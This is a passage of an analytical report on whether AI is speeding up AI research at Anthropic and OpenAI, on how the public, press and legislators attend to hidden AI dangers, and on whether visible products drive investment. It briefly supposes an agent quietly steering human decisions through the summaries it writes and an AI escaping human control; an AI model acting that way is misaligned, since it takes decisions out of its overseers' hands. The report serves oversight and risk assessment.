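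Timing also makes it harder to attribute the jump at Mythos to AI assistance. Mythos could not have helped build itself from the start, so any AI help in its development came mostly from weaker models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd drew partly on a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers and thought the uplift was probably too small to explain the jump. Help from Mythos itself would show up only in later models, many of which the public has not seen.

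AI is still far from running AI research alone. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". METR mainly measured people doing research faster with AI.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters for the previous section's dispute over computing power, because people who expect a chip shortage to slow progress would hope to see early signs of it by now. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck.

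### Evidence that only METR saw

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

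Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, since METR's overall judgement is more confident than the AECI scores alone would justify. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing the full document would probably not settle the matter, but it would let other experts look for mistakes.

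The public therefore has to consider how far to trust METR. In its favour, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it openly criticised the redactions while acknowledging that this could lead companies to refuse it access in future. It also does not seem to have merely found what it was looking for. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

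There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. One METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

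Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His agreement is some evidence that METR did not misread the data, but he is not an independent judge.

### Checking Anthropic's own risk reports

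METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research earlier in the year. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

In May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer choices were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that matters more in a small sample.

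METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal before that point, and this could be dangerous too. A survey in which no one was willing to call the model a replacement for a researcher would not address that risk.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests since the model's release and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic's other support was also largely private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied substantially on internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

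Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating.

The private version of the August report, which METR read, was less definite about the factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the company thought the acceleration was.

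The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

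In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on how one reads the policy. If AI alone has to double the pace, a research speed-up of 1.7 falls short, but if the total pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause, METR's best guess is about at the threshold.

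In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published alongside the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date.

Such a threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, and crossing it does not make a model dangerous. But the public learned of METR's view almost four months after the date in question. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in nearly eight months.

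### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, though no outside group has examined its claims as METR did Anthropic's. In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

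Astra fell short of OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which requires the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, a higher bar than giving them an intern.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so 3.1 of them is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

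This ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also cautions, it does not mean that agents do three quarters of the research, or that they could replace three researchers for each one on the staff. In an hour, an agent might write code that would take a person a day, or it might pursue a mistaken approach and produce work that someone later throws away.

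The median researcher's use of agents also grew, from a modest amount in January to more than $600 a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they did more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is modest but useful because it is about what people did rather than how productive they felt.

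In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran a record number per person. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so it cannot attribute the increase to agents alone.

Agents' success depends on the length and type of the task. OpenAI said in September that success rates had generally risen between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Longer tasks still needed a lot of human steering. In the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided, whatever the overall success rate.

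OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a second post titled *Research acceleration*. The table includes results from that post as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

| Work given to agents | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | More than half of the successes needed human intervention | September |
| Research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% completed without human help | November |
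| Checks on training runs | 79% successful | November |
| Complex code for inference (running trained models) | 75% failed | November |

An agent that handles most checks on training runs but fails at most of the difficult inference code can save researchers a lot of time, but it can't replace them. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and its September analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The excluded tasks probably include many of the most open-ended ones, so the success rates may be too high.

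OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that agents produce, which fits this account but is a weak measure of who decides. A person can choose a year's research direction in a sentence, while an agent may need thousands of lines to carry out a minor part of it. An agent could also influence important decisions without producing much text labelled as planning, for example by summarising the results on which people base those decisions.

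### Why staff estimates are unreliable

Employees who use AI every day may misjudge how much it helps them. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

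Those tools are long out of date, so the trial provides little evidence about how useful AI is now. It still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, even just after doing the work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that suggest AI was by then speeding developers up. But the method had become unreliable because developers had grown reluctant to work without AI. The people and tasks left in the experiment were no longer typical. Finding people willing to work without AI for comparison gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

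METR (2026) has also studied how people's answers change with the question. In a survey it published in May, the median participant reported that AI had made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people spend some of the time they save on tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Participants also estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable, around when the developers in the trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported.

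The estimates from inside Anthropic are much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If researchers really were 12 times as fast, research would be almost four times as fast under Kwa's formula, about twice what METR found.

The most contested claim came with Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Anthropic estimated that its staff had become about four times as productive, and said it took the figure seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research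 considers this very unlikely. If it were true, powerful AI would probably be much closer than Redwood Research had thought.

The fourfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. With Kwa's weights for labour and computing power, a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast. Yet in April Anthropic said the effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling. Staff may have been thinking only of coding, or counting extra work of little value. If not, computing power must limit research more than Kwa assumed.

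Counting lines of code doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it can also overstate the gain. *When AI builds itself* calls Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The larger figures (eight for code, 12 in the polls) do not really conflict with METR's figure of two, because they describe parts of the work or how fast it feels, while METR tried to measure how quickly the models were getting better.

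### From clear tasks to open-ended research

Even METR's more careful figure depends mostly on tasks with clear answers. Researchers also have to choose which question to study, notice when an odd result matters, and decide when to give up on a promising idea, and these decisions have no clear answers to grade against. If models are improving much faster at graded tasks than at these decisions, AECI overstates how much better they have become as researchers.

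Some of the most striking internal results come from tasks that can be graded automatically. In one Anthropic test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can time the code, so the model can try many changes and keep what works. Few research problems give such quick and reliable feedback, and the result does not mean that Anthropic can now train models 52 times as fast.

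There is also evidence of progress on vaguer work. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Even vague coding tasks are usually easier to judge than research ideas, but a rise of about 50 percentage points is hard to attribute entirely to training for tests.

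In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses records of real work to check forecasts of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's time horizons are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

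These are strong grounds for doubting forecasts that extend a benchmark trend directly to AI that can do years of research alone, but weaker grounds for doubting that research has already become faster. A researcher can divide a week's project into two-hour tasks, give them to agents and correct the agents' work along the way. The project would then finish sooner even if the agents' time horizon stayed short. The records also depend on which tasks staff chose to hand over. Staff may give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved.

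Outsiders can run their own tests only on models they can access, and those tests are becoming less informative too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Longer and less tidy tasks would test them better, but finding out how long each task takes a human means paying skilled people for days or weeks of work. By the time that work is finished, the company may already be using a newer model.

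## Do the public, the press and lawmakers attend to the dangerous capabilities?

Americans mostly picture AI as a chatbot, and state legislatures have passed far more laws on fabricated media than on the most powerful models. But in 2026 attention also turned to dangers few people could see for themselves, usually after a company or one of its employees chose to speak about them.

### Why attention might go astray

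In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people picked first place for most of them. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place. Tversky and Kahneman called judging frequency by ease of recall the availability heuristic. Someone who chats with an AI every day can recall hundreds of examples of it chatting but probably none of it running a training experiment.

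Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) found that laypeople's fear of a hazard depended largely on how much dread it inspired, and that dread was higher for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. Slovic also rated hazards by how new, unobservable and poorly understood they were. Experts' judgements more closely matched the expected number of deaths. An AI that escapes human control would score high for both dread and unfamiliarity, so people may seldom think of this danger but become very alarmed once somebody describes it.

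Whether anyone describes a dangerous AI capability to the public depends partly on journalists, officials and campaigners. Roger Kasperson and colleagues argued in 1988 that these groups can amplify or dampen information about a risk as they pass it on. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had no immediate victims, yet it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. This research suggests that less visible AI capabilities will be neglected for long periods, with sudden bursts of alarm.

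### What people use

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. According to Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Less than 0.5% named AI agents, the category closest to agentic coding, according to the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026).

This measures salience about as directly as a survey can, though it doesn't show what people fear. The second-place answer complicates the idea that attention follows first-hand experience. Some respondents mentioned films such as *The Terminator*, so fiction can make a danger vivid to people who have never experienced anything like it.

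People use AI for more than they picture when they think of it, but these uses are still far from the dangerous capabilities. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Some 42% of all adults used them to search for information, and 24% used them to make or edit images or videos. While 44% of adults used ChatGPT, only 6% used Claude, which is popular with programmers.

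In a 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI and academic economists classified what people type into ChatGPT. Writing made up 28.1% of messages and tutoring or teaching 10.2%, according to a summary in the newsletter forklightning. Programming made up 4.2%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 105 million. The study covered consumer accounts, so it missed most of the programming that companies do with AI.

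By contrast, coding was the largest use of the Claude.ai chatbot in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. But Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding moving from conversations, in which a person works alongside Claude, to more automated use through the interface that software uses to call the model.

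People who use the chat window also tend to get a weaker model. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company's more capable Opus models handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but only 10% of conversations in ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. To produce a blog post, a typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took a single human request. Someone who has only chatted with Claude has probably not seen its best model or how much it can do alone.

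Most people also don't pay for AI. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT passed that mark in December 2026, when about one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users paid. This figure includes businesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of one in eighteen, which counted only consumer plans. In June, *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reported that 3% of US households paid for AI for personal use.

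In August OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats but limited a new option for more reliable answers to subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026). Free users who chat without limit may feel they know AI very well.

### What gets noticed when it launches

Three pairs of events from 2025 show how differently the public responds to visible and less visible progress. In each pair, an image or video product appeared within a week of a notable result in coding or research. The companies reported the usage figures themselves.

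| Image or video launch | Early use | Less visible result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's new image generator, March 25 | 130 million people made more than 700 million images in just over a week | METR's finding, March 19, that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months |
| Google's Veo 3, which makes video with sound, May 20 | More than 40 million videos in about seven weeks | Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, May 14, a coding agent that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% |
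| OpenAI's Sora video app, September 30 | A million downloads in under five days | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, which the company said could stay on a complex task for more than 30 hours |

AlphaEvolve is the most telling of these examples because it is an early, modest form of AI research automation. The system was built on Gemini, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. People could not try this at home the way they could turn a family photograph into a cartoon.

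These comparisons measure how many people used a product, a measure that doesn't apply to research findings. They also leave out other evidence that the public had noticed AI could write software. Collins Dictionary, for example, made "vibe coding", which means programming by describing to an AI what you want, its word of the year for 2025. But the term describes a convenience for amateurs and doesn't convey that the same skill can be used to attack computers or speed up AI research.

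Companies strongly influence what the press covers. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), an analysis of British newspapers and websites by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, found that nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. If that still holds, a capability that a company uses only internally has little chance of being reported.

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how chatbots came to dominate the conversation about AI. Bareis studied the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. The paper describes a cycle in which a few privileged speakers make dramatic claims and the media spread them. Journalists focused on chatbots' uncanny behaviour and on competition between technology giants.

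Bareis counts talk of an AI apocalypse as part of the hype. The study's list of prominent figures includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who warn about AI, as well as executives who sell it. On this view, catastrophic risk was already getting plenty of attention, at the expense of more immediate problems. Bareis examined only one newspaper and deliberately chose famous speakers, so the study is better at explaining how hype works than at measuring how much coverage each danger received. It does show that the press was discussing the end of humanity in 2023, so the danger was not simply neglected. But that discussion was tied to a chatbot, and when the chatbot seemed to stop improving, the fear could seem foolish.

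### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared talking to the model with talking to a doctoral-level expert in any subject. On launch day, the system that was supposed to send hard questions to a stronger version of the model broke down for part of the time, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Users also missed the friendlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed and soon brought back for subscribers. Within a week, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

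Independent tests gave little evidence of a slowdown. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it could complete with a 50% chance of success, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, was about an hour and a half. GPT-5 was not a great leap over o3, but at that rate the time horizon would double in six or seven months, in line with the trend METR had reported in March.

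Most users had no way to notice, because they had never used o3. In the days after the launch, Altman posted that fewer than 1% of free users had been using a reasoning model on a given day, and that GPT-5 had raised this to 7%. Plus subscribers already had access to reasoning models, the main advance of the previous year, but only 7% had been using one on a given day before the launch, compared with 24% after it.

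The ECI is another measure of the progress that ordinary users missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has the same score as the imaginary model in the earlier example had before it improved, and GPT-5 has the score it had afterward. The imaginary model improved greatly at a dangerous task but barely at an easy one, so someone who asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 everyday questions could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

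The critics were wrong to conclude that AI as a whole had stalled, though one important source of progress had. OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved since GPT-4, and improvements in pretraining may well be what most affects casual conversation.

### What people fear

Polls suggest that the public is paying attention to AI's dangers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted from September 24 to 28 by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or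 very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The last result is the best evidence in any of these polls that the public cares about a catastrophic risk. But the pollsters supplied the phrase "human control", which is hard to disagree with. Respondents may have been thinking of a rogue superintelligence, or of a program that rejects insurance claims without anyone checking them. Nearly as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, so the poll doesn't show which fear is stronger.

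Questions about specific harms mostly bring up jobs and household costs:

- **Jobs:** Seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a 37-country survey by Pew, more people expected job losses than job growth, as Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports.
- **Electricity:** In a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs and 24% about blackouts, against 21% for job losses.
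- **Privacy:** In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, as Gottfried and colleagues found.

People can foresee all of these harms in their own lives, through a pay cheque, an electricity bill or a leaked password. The electricity result is striking because power use is unrelated to what AI can do for the user. People can see a data centre but not the model inside it, and Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November elections.

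Since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In those three years, average concern hardly moved, while AI went from helping programmers finish a line of code to writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Because the question is about daily life, however, it might not capture growing alarm about what happens inside companies.

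The polls also show little sign that the events of 2026 made people want AI to slow down. In January, a Fox News poll found that 59% of respondents thought AI was moving too quickly. Pew found 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September, after an eventful summer. Pew let people answer "not sure", and if we exclude the 16% who did, its figure rises to 75%, higher than AP-NORC's. Differences between pollsters could easily hide a real change in public opinion of a few points, but probably not a very large one.

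Widespread but steady concern may not produce much action, because politicians have little to gain from an issue on which voters see no difference between the parties. Among American adults, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly between the two.

### What legislatures pass

According to Ballotpedia, which tracks American politics, 47 of the 50 US states had at least one law on deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) by the middle of 2025. Most of these laws deal with sexual images or election material. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The House of Representatives approved it by 409 votes to 2, and it became law in May 2025.

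Laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models came later, and only three states have passed them. California did so in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. By comparison, 47 states had passed the earlier kind of law, according to a count made over a year earlier.

The ratio of 47 deepfake laws to three laws on frontier developers exaggerates the difference in attention. Each state has its own criminal code, so banning fabricated sexual images nationwide through state law takes dozens of laws, many of them short additions to existing ones. There are only a few frontier developers, and California's law alone covers most of them. Depending on what they require, the three laws could affect the industry more or less than the 47 do.

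California's law also suggests that lawmakers can act on a danger they haven't seen first-hand if people they trust keep explaining it. The governor signed the law in September 2025, months before any model had caused alarm by breaking into computer systems. Experts and advocacy groups had been pressing for such a law since at least 2024, when the governor vetoed a stricter bill. But enacting one took two attempts in the state where most of the companies are based.

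Legislators also have good reasons to prefer deepfake laws, which can protect people this year. Fabricated sexual images harm real people, many of them teenagers, who can testify about it. The wrongdoer is usually a person, and legislatures already know how to write laws against publishing something. A law about loss of control has to address an event that has never happened, and experts disagree about which rules would prevent it.

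This defence works as long as the two kinds of law don't compete. A deepfake law that passes almost unanimously takes little time away from anything else. It would be a problem if lawmakers came to believe that dealing with deepfakes meant they had dealt with AI, and nobody can tell from a count of laws whether they believe this.

### When a hidden danger did get attention

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Bloomberg reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large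 banks to discuss the danger. Very few people had used the model, and only specialists could judge its most important capability.

The government had resisted regulating AI, but official attention soon turned into action. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models over capabilities most voters had never seen. The models returned on July 1.

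The third case began in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). At the time of the AP-NORC poll later that month, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that loss of control, "once the stuff of science fiction", was becoming a more pressing concern. They also noted that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and that President Trump had pushed back, citing competition with China.

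These cases fit Slovic's account of dread better than they fit the availability heuristic. Few people had experience of AI that could hack a bank, but most people had a bank account and already knew what hackers do, and extinction is even easier to understand.

The messengers also had something to lose, since a company that holds back its best model gives up sales and a researcher who resigns gives up a well-paid job. Their warnings therefore carried more weight than a press release would have. But calling a product too dangerous to sell is also a way of advertising it, as Bareis's account of hype would suggest. Critics accused OpenAI of this in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

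The claims about Mythos Preview were better supported than those about GPT-2 because others could check them. The maintainers of the affected software could see whether the flaws were real. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, in which Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the institute's smaller, weakly defended practice network. Coxon's warning was harder to verify because it concerned how companies behave and what future models might do.

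In each case, attention depended heavily on somebody inside a company. Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview internally and kept quiet about what it could do. Coxon could have resigned without saying why. The government could order two models withdrawn because they were already on the market, but the same order would not have affected a model that Anthropic used only for its own research. We know only about the cases in which somebody spoke, so we can infer little from three successes about how often such dangers stay hidden.

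The Hugging Face break-in is a partial exception, because the attack reached another organisation's computers. Cyber capabilities tend to leave evidence with outsiders, such as the victim of a break-in or the maintainer who must repair a security flaw. A company that says nothing may therefore be unable to keep the secret for long.

AI research automation usually leaves no such evidence. When an agent makes a training run more efficient, nobody outside the company has to repair anything. METR could study the acceleration at Anthropic from the inside only because the company agreed to open its records.

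## Does investment follow what consumers can see?

A popular AI product can add to catastrophic risk indirectly. When it catches the public's attention, investors and rival companies conclude that AI will be worth a great deal and spend more on chips and researchers. The extra spending leads to dangerous capabilities sooner and adds competitors, who all have a reason not to fall behind. Safety researchers and governments then have less time to prepare.

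Any step in this chain can fail. The money might have arrived anyway a few months later, or it might pay for advertising and customer service instead of stronger models. New competitors might also hire safety researchers. The first step is the easiest to check, because models closely related to ChatGPT and to the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model were already available, and most people had ignored them.

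### ChatGPT and its unnoticed twin

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3 since 2020, and a few days before ChatGPT's release OpenAI gave them text-davinci-003, a very similar model. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. By February 2023 ChatGPT had added 100 million users, as Bareis notes. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was only about $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month. Revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion during 2023.

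Rivals reacted quickly to ChatGPT. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On January 23, 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day. Google already knew such a system was possible, because it had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 without opening it to the general public. It learned from ChatGPT how much people wanted one.

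The chat window alone may not have driven this investment. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and newspapers were reporting advanced talks about more money in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT may also have been better than earlier models. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) started a long argument about this on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. Christiano had helped develop the method at OpenAI and wanted to know whether that work had sped up AI.

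One commenter thought ChatGPT caused excitement mainly because it was free and easy to use. Another had run several small Turing tests on an earlier model, text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. But text-davinci-003 is a fairer comparison, because OpenAI had also trained it with RLHF. Christiano himself credited a combination of causes. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant, made it easy to access, and released it to a public that did not know how far language models had come.

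### DeepSeek's delayed shock

DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024. The final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, according to the model's technical report. American companies were spending many times as much on their leading models. Specialists discussed the figure, but investors seemed unconcerned, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia closed at a record high on January 6.

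On January 20 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3, and offered it in a free app. A week later the app was at the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, about $589 billion, in the largest one-day loss any company had ever suffered. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry.

The low training cost that alarmed investors had been public for a month. R1 was a real advance on V3, so some of the reaction may have been to the new model. But R1 had been out for a week before the crash, and what changed in that week was mostly how many people had heard of it and tried it.

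The episode is weaker evidence that salience raises investment, because share prices fell. A visible product can move share prices by hundreds of billions of dollars with no change in the budgets that pay for research. Investors thought cheaper training might mean fewer chips, but the companies that buy the chips did not cut back. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced 2025 capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion, well above the year before. In late February the Chinese company Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud computing. Alphabet and Amazon had probably settled most of their plans before the panic over R1, so DeepSeek may have had little effect on them.

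### How many weeks did ChatGPT cost?

In the LessWrong comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, made one of the few attempts to quantify how a visible product affects AI investment. He wrote that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

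Christiano thought this was far too high. In his view, ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models, and they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also objected that many other events could be credited with the same investment, including the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, and the success of GPT-3. Giving each of them credit on this scale would add up to far more than the total change in investment.

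Habryka responded with a calculation. He guessed that investment in AI would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought it could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off:

$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion

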